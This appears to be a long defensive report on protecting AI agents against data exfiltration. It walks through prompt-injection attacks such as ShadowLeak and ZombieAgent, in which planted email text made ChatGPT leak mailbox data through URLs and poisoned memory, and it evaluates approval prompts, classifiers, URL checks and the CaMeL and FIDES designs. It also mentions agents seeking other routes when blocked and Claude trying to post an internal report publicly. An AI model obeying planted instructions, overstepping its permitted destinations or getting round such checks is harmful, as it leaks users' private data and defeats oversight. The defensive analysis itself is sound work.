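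The study compared four prompts. Volunteers approved 55.0% of unsafe requests when the prompt gave a short description of the action, 43.3% when it also gave the action's exact details, and 32.5% when they could see the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps. The fourth prompt contained the same facts as the log but joined the relevant ones in a sentence: the attachment came from raw invoice rows, and the agent was about to send it to the auditor. With this prompt, volunteers approved 24.2% of unsafe requests.

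The detailed prompts worked much better than the plain one. The difference between the last two prompts may be due to chance, since each group had only 20 people and the adjusted estimate ranged from about 20 percentage points better to 4 worse. The median decision took 33 seconds with the fourth prompt, compared with 16 with the plain one, and approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% to 85.8%.

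The earlier incidents showed that an approver needs to see the real recipients, the full content and every outside URL, in a preview that does not load outside images. The prompt should also mark anyone outside the company, show who can open a channel or web page, and make the host in each URL easy to spot. The study's results suggest adding the user's original request, word for word, and the sources of the message, especially confidential files and text written by strangers.

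In the Cyberhaven test, a prompt that listed the board papers among the report's sources would have given the user a reason to open the report before publication, even if the agent itself had not mentioned the papers.

The information in an approval prompt has to come from the software's own records, because a manipulated agent can misdescribe its message. The system also has to send exactly what the person approved, and ask again if the recipient or content changes after approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that a prompt should show whether the user can undo the action. Moving a file to another folder deserves less attention than sending it to a client, because the move can be undone.

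Volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either of the study's best prompts, the log or the one-sentence summary, when the violation depended on several earlier steps. Hossain and colleagues also tested a software monitor that tracked where each file's contents came from and blocked actions that broke the user's restrictions or that it could not trace. For one agent, the monitor reduced the share of unsafe actions carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%. Human approval is therefore more useful as a second check than as the only one.

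### Auto mode: a classifier in place of the person

Anthropic addresses approval fatigue with auto mode, in which a classifier checks Claude Code's actions before they run. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, skip this check, as do edits inside the project folder. Most others, including web requests and calls to outside tools, go to the classifier, which is a separate language model. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it decides to block the action, it evaluates it again, this time reasoning before it decides.

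The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or anything the agent has read. The agent therefore can't argue the classifier into approving a command, and text planted by a stranger never reaches the classifier directly. A separate check scans incoming material and warns the agent if any of it looks like a prompt injection.

A blocked agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. In an interactive session, Claude Code asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, though the agent may ask earlier. Auto mode therefore mostly replaces human review rather than selecting which actions a person should review.

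Anthropic published these error rates in March:

| Test | Quick decision alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked (10,000 from Anthropic staff) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions beyond what the user wanted, missed (52) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Invented attempts to send data out, missed (1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second step removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more bad actions through. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real examples, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not asked the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

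Later figures for auto mode are better. In Anthropic's study with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It caught 800 that testers had approved, while testers caught 6 that it had allowed. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and Anthropic then gave it more context, such as whether a code repository was public. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and the improvement held on attacks that Anthropic had not seen.

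Anthropic also reports that none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that auto mode helps, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time with no safeguards. The same evaluation provides stronger evidence for automatic review in its results for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex's own review mode reduced the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

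Anthropic sells the agent and benefits when people let it work for longer, so independent replication would be useful. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a less favorable result for automatic review, though it did not test Anthropic's classifier. Among 113 people without software backgrounds, those who decided on every action themselves blocked about 6 percentage points more overreach than an automatic reviewer did. The gap may be due to chance, and those people faced only 18 requests, 7 of them bad, so they had little time to get tired.

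Auto mode still spread quickly. It became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans on 14 August, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November. Nearly all of Anthropic's staff use it, according to remarks quoted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026). In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on three plans, including Team, but the evidence it has published is specifically about Claude Code.

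Office work may be harder to judge. In the Singaporean and Korean meeting task, a classifier like this would see an email to five people and a request to summarise a meeting, but not the notes that marked the remark about suing as private, because it doesn't read the agent's sources. It should do better when the destination is wrong. Inside Anthropic, Claude once failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, much like the agents in PixelLeak. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

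### The cost of reviewing a day's messages

Suppose a company has 200 employees, and each employee's agent takes 40 outgoing actions a day, such as sending an email or sharing a file. That makes 8,000 actions. Suppose also that 8 of them, or one in a thousand, would do harm. The time needed for review is

reviewer time = actions × share flagged × seconds per review

If the software flags a share d of the harmful actions, and reviewers miss a share m of those, then

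harmful actions that go out = 8 × (1 − d × (1 − m))

For the plain and detailed prompts, the table uses review times and miss rates from Hossain and colleagues. For the flags, it uses Anthropic's March error rates. For tired reviewers, it uses the 5% catch rate of Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts and keeps the review time at 16 seconds.

| What people review | Reviews a day | Total time | Share missed by reviewers | Harmful actions that go out |
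|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | – | 8 |
| Everything, plain prompt | 8,000 | 36 hours | 55% | 4.4 |
| Everything, plain prompt, tired reviewers | 8,000 | 36 hours | 95% | 7.6 |
| Everything, detailed prompt | 8,000 | 73 hours | 24% | 1.9 |
| Flags from the quick decision, detailed prompt | 687 | 6.3 hours | 24% | 2.3 |
| Flags from both steps, detailed prompt | 39 | 21 minutes | 24% | 3.0 |

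If tired people review everything, the company spends 36 hours a day to stop less than one harmful action. The 24% is almost certainly too optimistic for reviewing everything with the detailed prompt, which has the best result in the table, because it comes from people who knew that many requests were bad. Here only one in a thousand is. With flags from both steps, about one request in six is harmful, so reviewers have good reason to stay alert.

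For sensitive data, the best choice might be for a person to review every action that the quick first decision flags. This takes each employee about two minutes a day and misses fewer harmful actions than reviewing only those that both steps flag. Anthropic uses the second step to clear false alarms, which makes sense for a programmer who wants no interruptions, but a finance department might prefer to have a person do it.

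The figures are rough. Anthropic measured the error rates on coding actions, and a classifier for office email could do much worse. The number of harmful actions is invented. Halving it would halve the last column but hardly change the reviewing time.

### Which actions should always wait

A classifier will miss some bad actions, so a company should also require a person's approval for a few kinds of action. The best candidates are rare, hard to undo and likely to expose data to outsiders. Examples are publishing on the open web, creating a link that works without a login, giving an outsider access to a folder, and sending an attachment to an outside address for the first time. Changes to the agent's own permissions or saved skills should also need approval, because they affect everything the agent does later.

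Approval rules must depend on what a message contains as well as where it goes. Copilot Cowork exempted messages to oneself from approval, which looked safe only because the exemption didn't account for outside images. An internal post should need approval if it contains an outside link the company has never used before, but a plain note to a colleague can be sent without approval.

PromptArmor's longer list for Copilot Cowork also covers scheduling meetings and changing or deleting files. A person reviewing all of these for a busy agent would be checking almost everything it does.

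Some actions are better blocked than left to an approval prompt. Anthropic's classifier is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Either option takes longer than clicking "Approve", which is an advantage for an action that should rarely happen. The block also has to cover other ways of getting the same result, because agents tend to look for them when refused permission.

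Yan tested letting people write these rules themselves by having one group choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, including sending information and reading private data. Their prompts fell from 18.0 to 10.9 over a simulated day, but they blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than people who were asked about every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions themselves. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. They also did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting the rules. A security team would probably do better than individual employees by setting a few firm rules for everyone.

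### Do approvals defeat the purpose of an agent?

A common objection to approvals is that they use up the time that companies buy agents to save. This is fair if a person has to approve everything. In the example above, reviewing 40 actions with the detailed prompt would take each employee 22 minutes a day, possibly longer than writing some of the messages by hand. People will turn the prompts off in that case, as many Claude Code users did.

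The objection is much weaker if only a short list of actions needs approval. With flags from both steps, each employee would see about one request a week. One compulsory approval a day for publishing or sharing outside the company would add 33 seconds. Much of an agent's value comes from finding material and writing the draft, which it can do before anyone has to approve anything.

Waiting for approval can still be a nuisance when the agent works overnight, but the agent can finish everything else and leave the last step for the morning. In Cyberhaven's task, the report covered six months of product performance, so the company would probably have lost little by publishing it a few hours later.

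The objection does hold for work that is almost all outgoing messages, such as answering thousands of customers a day. Reviewing each action, as in ServiceNow's supervised mode, would be unworkable at that volume. The company can instead limit the agent to the records of the customer it is answering and let it send messages only to that customer. Even if someone manipulated the agent's reply, it could then leak very little.

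## ChatGPT's connected accounts: ShadowLeak and checks on outgoing links

An approval prompt helps only with actions that a product treats as sending something. Opening a web page looks like reading, so an agent may do it without approval, but the page's address can carry data out just as an email can. In 2025, the security company Radware used this gap to take private information from a Gmail account connected to ChatGPT.

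### ShadowLeak: a research task that leaked a mailbox

ChatGPT's Deep Research mode, which OpenAI launched in February 2025, spends five to 30 minutes reading web pages and documents, then writes a report. Users can connect it to private sources such as Gmail. With Gmail and web browsing both on, it meets Willison's three conditions for data theft.

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes an outsider's email that looked like routine correspondence about a company restructuring. It also contained instructions to find an employee's name and home address in the mailbox and put them in a URL. The agent acted on these instructions only when the user asked Deep Research to search the day's mail for information about a new employee. It read the outsider's email along with a genuine one from HR, then opened the URL without asking for approval. The user saw nothing unusual.

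Radware reports that the final version of its email worked every time in repeated tests. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) gives a 50% success rate for evidently the same email. Neither company says how many times it ran the test, and Radware had several versions of the email, so both figures could be right.

In ShadowLeak, the request that leaked the data came from OpenAI's servers, where the agent runs, rather than from the employee's browser, as in EchoLeak. It therefore didn't pass through the company's web gateway, which inspects traffic leaving the office, and security software on the employee's laptop could detect only an ordinary ChatGPT session. A content security policy would not have blocked the request either, because no page in the browser made it. ChatGPT already restricted the addresses of images in its answers, which earlier researchers had used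 to leak data, but Radware found no comparable limit on the pages that the agent could open.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, then confirmed the fix on 3 September. When Radware (2025) announced the attack two weeks later, it said such threats were nearly impossible for business customers to detect because they leave no evidence on the customer's network. OpenAI was better placed to detect the attack because its servers made every request, but customers could not inspect those servers.

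The first repair stopped ChatGPT from adding data to an address, but Radware found that mailbox data could still get out. Radware reported this second attack, ZombieAgent, that September, and OpenAI fixed it in mid-December, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*. Radware (2026) adds that an attacker could plant rules in ChatGPT's long-term memory to keep it leaking data in later sessions without another email. A Radware vice president says in the announcement that attackers are already exploiting companies' poor visibility into what agents do in the cloud. The announcement gives no example, and Radware sells protection against such attacks.

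### Checking the whole address

On 28 January 2026, OpenAI described a more general safeguard in OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). The obvious approach would be to let agents open only well-known sites. OpenAI gives two reasons why this falls short. Many trusted sites redirect visitors to other sites, and a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them. OpenAI therefore checks the exact address instead of the site's reputation:

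1. A crawler, the kind of program that search engines use to find pages, records addresses that appear on the public web. It has no access to anyone's conversations or accounts.
2. When an agent is about to fetch an address automatically, ChatGPT looks for that exact address in the crawler's index.
3. If the address is there, the agent can load it.
4. If it is not, ChatGPT either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user and waits.

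Suppose again that Alice's agent adds the room number from her calendar to an image address. The crawler may have recorded the logo's usual address, but it hasn't crawled her calendar, so it is unlikely to have recorded the version ending in "room=14". ChatGPT would treat that version as unverified even if the host were well known. The check doesn't depend on identifying the room number as private or detecting the instructions that led the agent to add it. The same kind of check on images in Copilot's answers would probably have stopped EchoLeak and SearchLeak, because the hosts were on Microsoft's list but the full addresses were new.

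The user sees a warning that the link is unverified and may share information from the conversation with another site. In its March article, OpenAI calls this safeguard Safe Url and says that ChatGPT either shows the user the information it would send and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request. Showing the information is much better than asking someone to spot a customer's name in a long address. OpenAI also applies Safe Url to Deep Research and its Atlas browser.

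The check can also flag harmless links. The crawler may not have found a page published this morning, and it should not have a record of private links to shared documents. Links it has no record of would trigger a warning or send the agent to a different source, though this would probably happen less often than with a short list of approved sites.

Willison (2026) reported in July that researchers had extracted a user's name, home city and employer through a similar leak in Claude. Anthropic fixed it more bluntly, by stopping Claude's web-fetching tool from following links it found in the pages it fetched. This is easier to enforce than a huge index, but it also prevents some useful research, which often requires following links from one page to another.

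### What the address check does not cover

OpenAI promises only to prevent an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address it fetches. A known page can still contain false information, attempts to trick the reader or planted instructions. The check also doesn't cover whether an agent should send an email or upload a file.

Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* points out that, even within that narrow promise, an agent can leak a little information through its choice of which known page to open. The post suggests limiting repeat visits to the same address within a session, which would reduce how much an attacker could learn. It still calls the check a significant improvement, which seems fair, because leaking a whole contract this way would be far harder than putting its text in a new address.

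The check also has to be in every product that can make a request. In early 2023, Embrace The Red told OpenAI that data could leak through images. OpenAI added its first safeguard that December but left it out of the Mac and iPhone apps. A developer who doesn't know about a safeguard can easily build a new feature without it.

Several leaks in 2026 sent data out by routes that OpenAI had not guarded and that a check on web addresses can't cover. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes one such route in the isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code. According to The Hacker News (2026), OpenAI fixed it on 20 February, and there was no evidence that anyone had exploited it maliciously. In September, Check Point showed that data from a connected Gmail account could pass to another person's ChatGPT account through an internal service that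 both accounts used. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that OpenAI closed that route.

### Lockdown Mode: turning the exits off

OpenAI offers a stricter option, Lockdown Mode, for people who handle sensitive data. It announced the mode in February 2026 for several managed plans, including Enterprise (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026), and extended it to personal and self-serve Business accounts in June. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads saved copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request to an outside site.

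OpenAI's current help page, *Lockdown Mode*, says that the setting also turns off Deep Research and agent mode and may prevent ChatGPT from showing images. With it on, ShadowLeak could not have worked as Radware demonstrated it, because the user would not have had Deep Research. Losing that feature would be a serious drawback for an employee who bought ChatGPT mainly to research new suppliers. Willison (2026) concludes that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, replied in effect that the trade-off is worthwhile only for people at higher risk.

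In managed workspaces, Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically disable every connected app, so administrators have to choose which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises against any action that writes to a place outsiders might see, even through a trusted app. It considers reading from a trusted app less risky but warns that the app can supply the data an attacker wants. Lockdown Mode also doesn't change network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it would not prevent a coding agent from publishing screenshots as in PixelLeak.

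The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that a flaw in how ChatGPT displayed web code, not in the model, let data escape even with Lockdown Mode on. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September.

### Silent Egress: the same attack against different defences

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Egress*, measured how much protection each layer gave. The eBay researchers built an agent on qwen2.5:7b, a small open-weight model, and asked it to summarise web pages containing planted instructions. The agent sent data to the researchers' collection server in 423 of 480 runs (88%), and in none of 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, its final answer looked normal, so a filter that inspected only the answer would have missed nearly all of them.

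They then tested one version of the attack against eight sets of defences and with none, using 30 runs for each:

| Layer | Defence | Agent tried to send data | Data left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No defence | 100% | 100% |
| Instructions to the model | Rule to ignore commands in web pages | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Instructions to the model | Tags marking web text as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Instructions to the model | Rule and tags together | 56.7% | 56.7% |
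| Network | List of permitted hosts | 100% | 0% |
| Network | Filter for suspicious addresses | 83.3% | 0% |
| Content | Filter for sensitive keywords | 23.3% | 0% |
| Content | Filter for random-looking strings | 0% | 0% |
| All | Every defence above | 0% | 0% |

The host list gives the clearest result. The agent tried to send data in all 30 runs, and the software blocked it every time. But Lan and colleagues chose a destination that was plainly not on the list, so any working list would have blocked it. They acknowledge that an attacker might send data through a permitted site, as happened in the Microsoft cases.

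The other zeros are less convincing. The filter for suspicious addresses blocks certain words, including "collect", which appears in the paper's example attack addresses, so its result may reflect the wording of the test more than an ability to detect threats. The content filters inspect requests, so it is unclear why they would stop the model from attempting one. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking strings when this monitoring is active, but don't explain how it would detect the monitoring. The second content filter had nothing to block because the model made no attempts.

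Data that leaves in pieces should be harder for content filters to catch. In half of the original 480 runs, the planted instructions had the agent split the data across several requests. This made the attack less reliable, with some data leaving in 77% of runs instead of 99%. But the first request contained detectable sensitive data in only 26% of runs, down from 97%. Lan and colleagues did not test their content filters on the split version, so they did not measure how often a filter misses it. They recommend comparing requests across a whole session and limiting how many an agent can make.

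The attack rate is weak evidence about current office agents, because the model was small and the researchers gave it the secret directly, with hardly any safety instructions. The difference between persuading a model and blocking a request is more likely to apply to other systems, because a host list works the same way whichever model makes the request.

### Choosing controls for each exit

| Control | What it blocks | What can still get out |
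|---|---|---|
| List of permitted hosts | Requests to all other hosts | Data that a permitted host passes on |
| Check of the exact address | New addresses, even on trusted hosts | Small hints, and data sent by other routes |
| No outside images | Automatic fetches when someone opens a message | Pages the agent opens, and links people click |
| No link previews | Fetches by the chat program | Links people click |
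| DLP on the agent's actions | Data that the software recognises | Reworded, split or context-dependent information |

A list of permitted hosts suits an agent with a narrow job. An agent that reconciles invoices may need only the accounting system and two banks, so a short list barely limits its work. A research agent needs thousands of sites, so checking exact addresses is more practical. Codex lets users list permitted domains and restrict the types of request that the agent makes. Restricting it to requests that fetch pages does not prevent leaks like ShadowLeak, which used that kind of request to send data out.

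Removing outside images and disabling previews are easy ways to protect messages that people read. They would not have affected ShadowLeak, because the agent made the request itself.

DLP has the widest reach in principle because it can inspect emails, uploads and web addresses. But it can only inspect actions it detects, and software on the company's own network could not detect ShadowLeak's actions. Newer products try to track the agent more closely. Cyberhaven's product, which Help Net Security describes, captures an agent's prompts, tool calls and file reads, and is meant to contain sensitive data before it leaves. The announcement gives no catch rate or false-alarm rate. It would still be difficult to judge whether a remark suits its recipient, as in the Singaporean and Korean meeting task.

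Some DLP rules act earlier, when the agent reads content, as Microsoft's rule on outside email does. *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* (Redmond, 2026) describes similar rules that keep protected documents out of Copilot's answers. Copilot shows a notice when it excludes a document, and since autumn 2026 companies have been able to link that notice to their own guidance. These rules work best for a small set of highly sensitive files, since Copilot can't help with anything they exclude.

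When an agent runs on a vendor's servers, a company can restrict the agent's outgoing traffic only through the controls the vendor provides. Before connecting a mailbox, the company should ask which addresses the agent can open unprompted and whether this varies by feature.

### What the logs have to show

If a leak does happen, an investigator needs to reconstruct it. For each action that could send data out, the log should contain:

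- the agent, with its version and any skill or scheduled task it was running;
- the person whose account it used, and that person's request;
- the emails, files and pages that it had read, with their authors;
- the destination and content, including the full web address, and whether anyone approved the action.

After ShadowLeak, a record of the agent and user would have shown whose mailbox was involved. A record of the source would have led the company to the outsider's email, which it could then look for in other mailboxes. The full web address would have shown what data the agent had sent out. Without that address, the company would know only that the agent had visited an unfamiliar site, and might have to assume that the entire mailbox had leaked.

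A chat transcript is not enough to detect a leak, because the agent's answers can look normal, as Silent Egress shows. The company's own network records are not enough either when the agent runs elsewhere. OpenAI's compliance records for managed customers cover app use, shared data and connected sources. OpenAI's announcement does not mention the full addresses of pages that agents open, so a customer should test whether the records include them. A log with full addresses will also contain any data leaked through them, so the company has to restrict who can read it.

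### Stopping an agent and cleaning up

The company first has to stop the current run and cancel the agent's scheduled tasks. It then has to withdraw the agent's access to each connected system, including any tokens that still work. This is much easier if the agent has its own identity, as with Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, because an administrator can disable the agent without locking Alice out of her mailbox. If the agent uses Alice's password, the company has to change it, and she may lose half a day's work.

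Removing the planted email may not be enough. ZombieAgent's rules could remain in ChatGPT's memory, and a poisoned skill stays in Copilot Cowork's folder until someone deletes it. Matsuoka warns that replacing the model leaves a malicious skill in place, and that restoring a backup can bring back the same problem. The company should check memory, skills, settings and backups before it reconnects the agent. It should also cancel any passwords or download links the agent might have exposed.

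Employees can reduce the damage beforehand. After Check Point's Gmail demonstration, CNews' *Чужую почту в Gmail можно читать с помощью ChatGPT* (2026) advised users to disconnect apps they no longer need and choose "Always ask" for the rest, where ChatGPT offers it. An approval prompt might have helped in that demonstration, because ChatGPT read the victim's mail while answering an ordinary request, and being asked to let it open Gmail would have seemed odd. The prompt would have helped less against ShadowLeak, because the user had asked the agent to read the mail.

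### When an alarm comes too late

In Check Point's test, the only visible trace was a small label reading "Talked to Gmail". According to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026), the label appeared after ChatGPT had read the mail, so the victim had no chance to stop ChatGPT from reading it.

Faster monitoring reduces repeated leaks but cannot undo the first one. If an agent leaks once and then r more times a day until someone stops it t days later, the total is

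leaks = 1 + r × t

If an agent leaks data once and then twice more each day, a company that stops it after three days will have had seven leaks, while one that stops it within an hour will probably have had only one. Quick detection is therefore valuable against an attack like ZombieAgent, which can continue for months.

It does much less against a single request containing one name or figure, which may look like any other page visit and finishes before a person could read an alert. The company may still have time to change a leaked password, but it can't change a leaked home address, such as the one Radware's test email extracted.

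## CaMeL and FIDES: tracking where data came from and who may receive it

In information-flow control, the software labels each piece of data with its origin and permitted readers when the agent reads it, keeps the labels attached while the agent works, and checks them before each action. The model can't change the labels, so the check works even when planted text has fooled the model. By contrast, a check on outgoing requests, like ChatGPT's check of web addresses, runs just before data is sent, usually without information about where the data came from.

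Defences that rely on a model's judgement tend to fail against patient attackers. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, describes how 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. These mostly used special prompts, extra training or filters, and most had attack success rates near zero in the results first reported for them. Attackers who could adapt their methods got past most of the defences over 90% of the time.

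Two systems published in 2025 take the other approach: CaMeL, from researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, and Microsoft's FIDES.

### One model plans and another reads

Both systems build on the dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools but never reads outside text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The software stores the quarantined model's answer under a name, and the privileged model can use that name to have the answer displayed or sent without seeing it.

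*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains a gap that the CaMeL team found in this pattern. For example, a user might ask an agent to send Bob a document when Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, and text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The agent then sends the document to the attacker, even though the privileged model never read the planted text.

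In CaMeL, the privileged model writes the whole plan in advance as a short program in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and records which earlier values each new value came from. The record shows that Bob's address came from the notes, and a policy can require the user's approval before the interpreter sends anything to an address from an untrusted source.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, in which the planning model decides one step at a time, as in an ordinary agent. When a tool returns untrusted material, FIDES stores it and shows the planner only a name for it. The planner can ask an isolated model about the material or open it, but opening it restricts what the agent may do afterwards.

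### The labels and the rule for combining them

CaMeL and FIDES store their labels differently, but one notation covers both. A label is a pair (i, R):

- i is the integrity of the data. It is T (trusted) if only trusted sources could have written the data, and U (untrusted) otherwise.
- R is the set of people who may read the data.

When the agent makes something new from two items, the new item's label is

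(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (i₁ ⊔ i₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

Here i₁ ⊔ i₂ is T only if both items are T, so the result is untrusted if either item is untrusted. Only people who could read both items may read the result.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered email. One message, from Priya, contains unreleased sales figures, and another is from Marco, who may not see them yet. After the agent has read both, only people allowed to read both messages may receive what it writes: {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}. The agent can't send Marco a reply on its own, even one that omits the figures. The rule can prevent leaks caused by the agent's poor judgement, but it also blocks some harmless replies.

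Costa and colleagues define two rules for the software to check before a tool call:

- **Integrity:** an action with consequences may go ahead only if the decision to take it, and the values it uses, are trusted.
- **Confidentiality:** data with readers R may go to recipients C only if C ⊆ R, which means that every recipient is a permitted reader.

Applied strictly, the integrity rule would stop an agent from forwarding a summary of a stranger's email. FIDES can therefore apply a more specific version to messages, which requires the decision to send and the list of recipients to be trusted but allows the text to come from outside.

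### One request through both systems

Suppose Alice asks her agent to "summarise this supplier's offer and send it to the finance team". The supplier emailed the offer to Alice and the finance team, and it contains a planted instruction to copy in an outsider. The main items have these labels:

| Item | Integrity | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's request, which names the finance team | Trusted | Anyone |
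| The offer | Untrusted | Alice, finance, supplier |
| The summary of the offer | Untrusted | Alice, finance, supplier |
| The outsider's address, taken from the offer | Untrusted | Alice, finance, supplier |

In CaMeL, the planner sees only Alice's request and writes something like this:

```
offer = read_offer()
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise the offer", offer)
send_email(to=finance_team, body=summary)
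```

The interpreter fetches the offer and passes it to the quarantined model. The planted instruction may fool that model, but the model can do no worse than write a bad summary. Before running the last line of the plan, the interpreter checks that the finance team's address is trusted and that the team may read the summary. Both checks pass, so the email goes only to the finance team. CaMeL has nothing to block because no line of the plan adds a recipient.

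The check becomes necessary if Alice instead asks the agent to send the summary "to everyone the offer says should have it". The plan then needs another line in which the quarantined model extracts the addresses from the offer. The outsider's address is labelled U, so the interpreter stops the program at `send_email` or asks Alice whether to proceed.

FIDES gives the same result for Alice's original request if its planner leaves the offer closed. If the planner opens it, the planted instruction enters the conversation and the conversation's label changes to U. The planner may then propose an email to both the finance team and the outsider, but FIDES blocks this call before the email tool runs.

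| Proposed email | Decision and recipients trusted? | Recipients all permitted readers? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| To finance, with the offer still closed to the planner | Yes | Yes | Sent |
| CaMeL: to addresses taken from the offer, including the outsider's | No | No | Blocked |
| FIDES: to finance and the outsider, after the planner opened the offer | No | No | Blocked |
| FIDES: to finance only, after the planner opened the offer | No | Yes | Blocked |

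The last row shows a false alarm, since Alice wanted that email sent. Another would occur if the supplier had written only to Alice. Costa and colleagues infer who may read an email from its sender and recipients, so the finance team would not be included, and the confidentiality rule would block Alice's own request.

Microsoft's sample policy for posting in Teams avoids both false alarms. It allows a message if the decision to send it is trusted or if everyone in the channel is permitted to read it, and otherwise requires the user's approval. This looser policy still stops the offer from reaching the outsider in this example, but it lets a manipulated planner write to colleagues.

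### Fewer attacks, and fewer finished tasks

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on the whole benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but this version completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59 but did not stop every attack.

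In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on the banking tasks with and without its policy checks. Without the checks, it completed 32 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2 and 34 of 48 with MiMo-v2.5. With them, it completed 18 of 48 with each model. Across both models, attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 runs without the checks and in none of 588 with them.

Separating planning from reading stopped most of the attacks. Adding the policies stopped the last few but cut the number of completed tasks by nearly half, a tradeoff a bank might accept. However, about two-thirds of the combinations of task and attack were easy for CaMeL, because the attack needed a tool that the plan for the user's task never used.

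CaMeL also needs more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an unprotected agent on the median AgentDojo task.

For FIDES, Costa and colleagues used GPT-4o and compared three agents on ordinary tasks without attacks:

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
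|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

The paper's headline result is that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both have the checks (the last two columns). A comparison with its current agent, which probably has no checks, is more useful to a company deciding whether to adopt FIDES. FIDES's average task completion rate is about 34 percentage points lower than that of an agent without checks.

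In the security test, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent without checks, and none against any agent with them. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues examined each one and concluded that none was a real breach.

Some of the tasks were lost because GPT-4o often confused the names of stored items or forgot to use the isolated model. With o1, OpenAI's early reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41% with GPT-4o. Costa and colleagues had not tried to make FIDES efficient, and each question to the isolated model adds a step. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports a token overhead of 1.88 times for a version of CaMeL and 29.6 times for a version of FIDES, which resends the whole history to the planner at every step.

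### What changed in 2026

CaMeL protects a single agent, but companies increasingly have one agent hand work to others, as ServiceNow's agents do. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a team of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. They then asked the team to send Julie a summary of the applicants on Slack. The first two agents treated the database text as untrusted, but the coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent treated the request as its user's own words and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

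The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent two inputs: one for instructions and one for data, which its planner can't see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. Averaged over five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and never with multi-CaMeL. The 0.2% is low because most of the benchmark's attacks don't depend on this weakness. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack with no protection, so the benchmark is too easy to show how much these defenses help a strong model.

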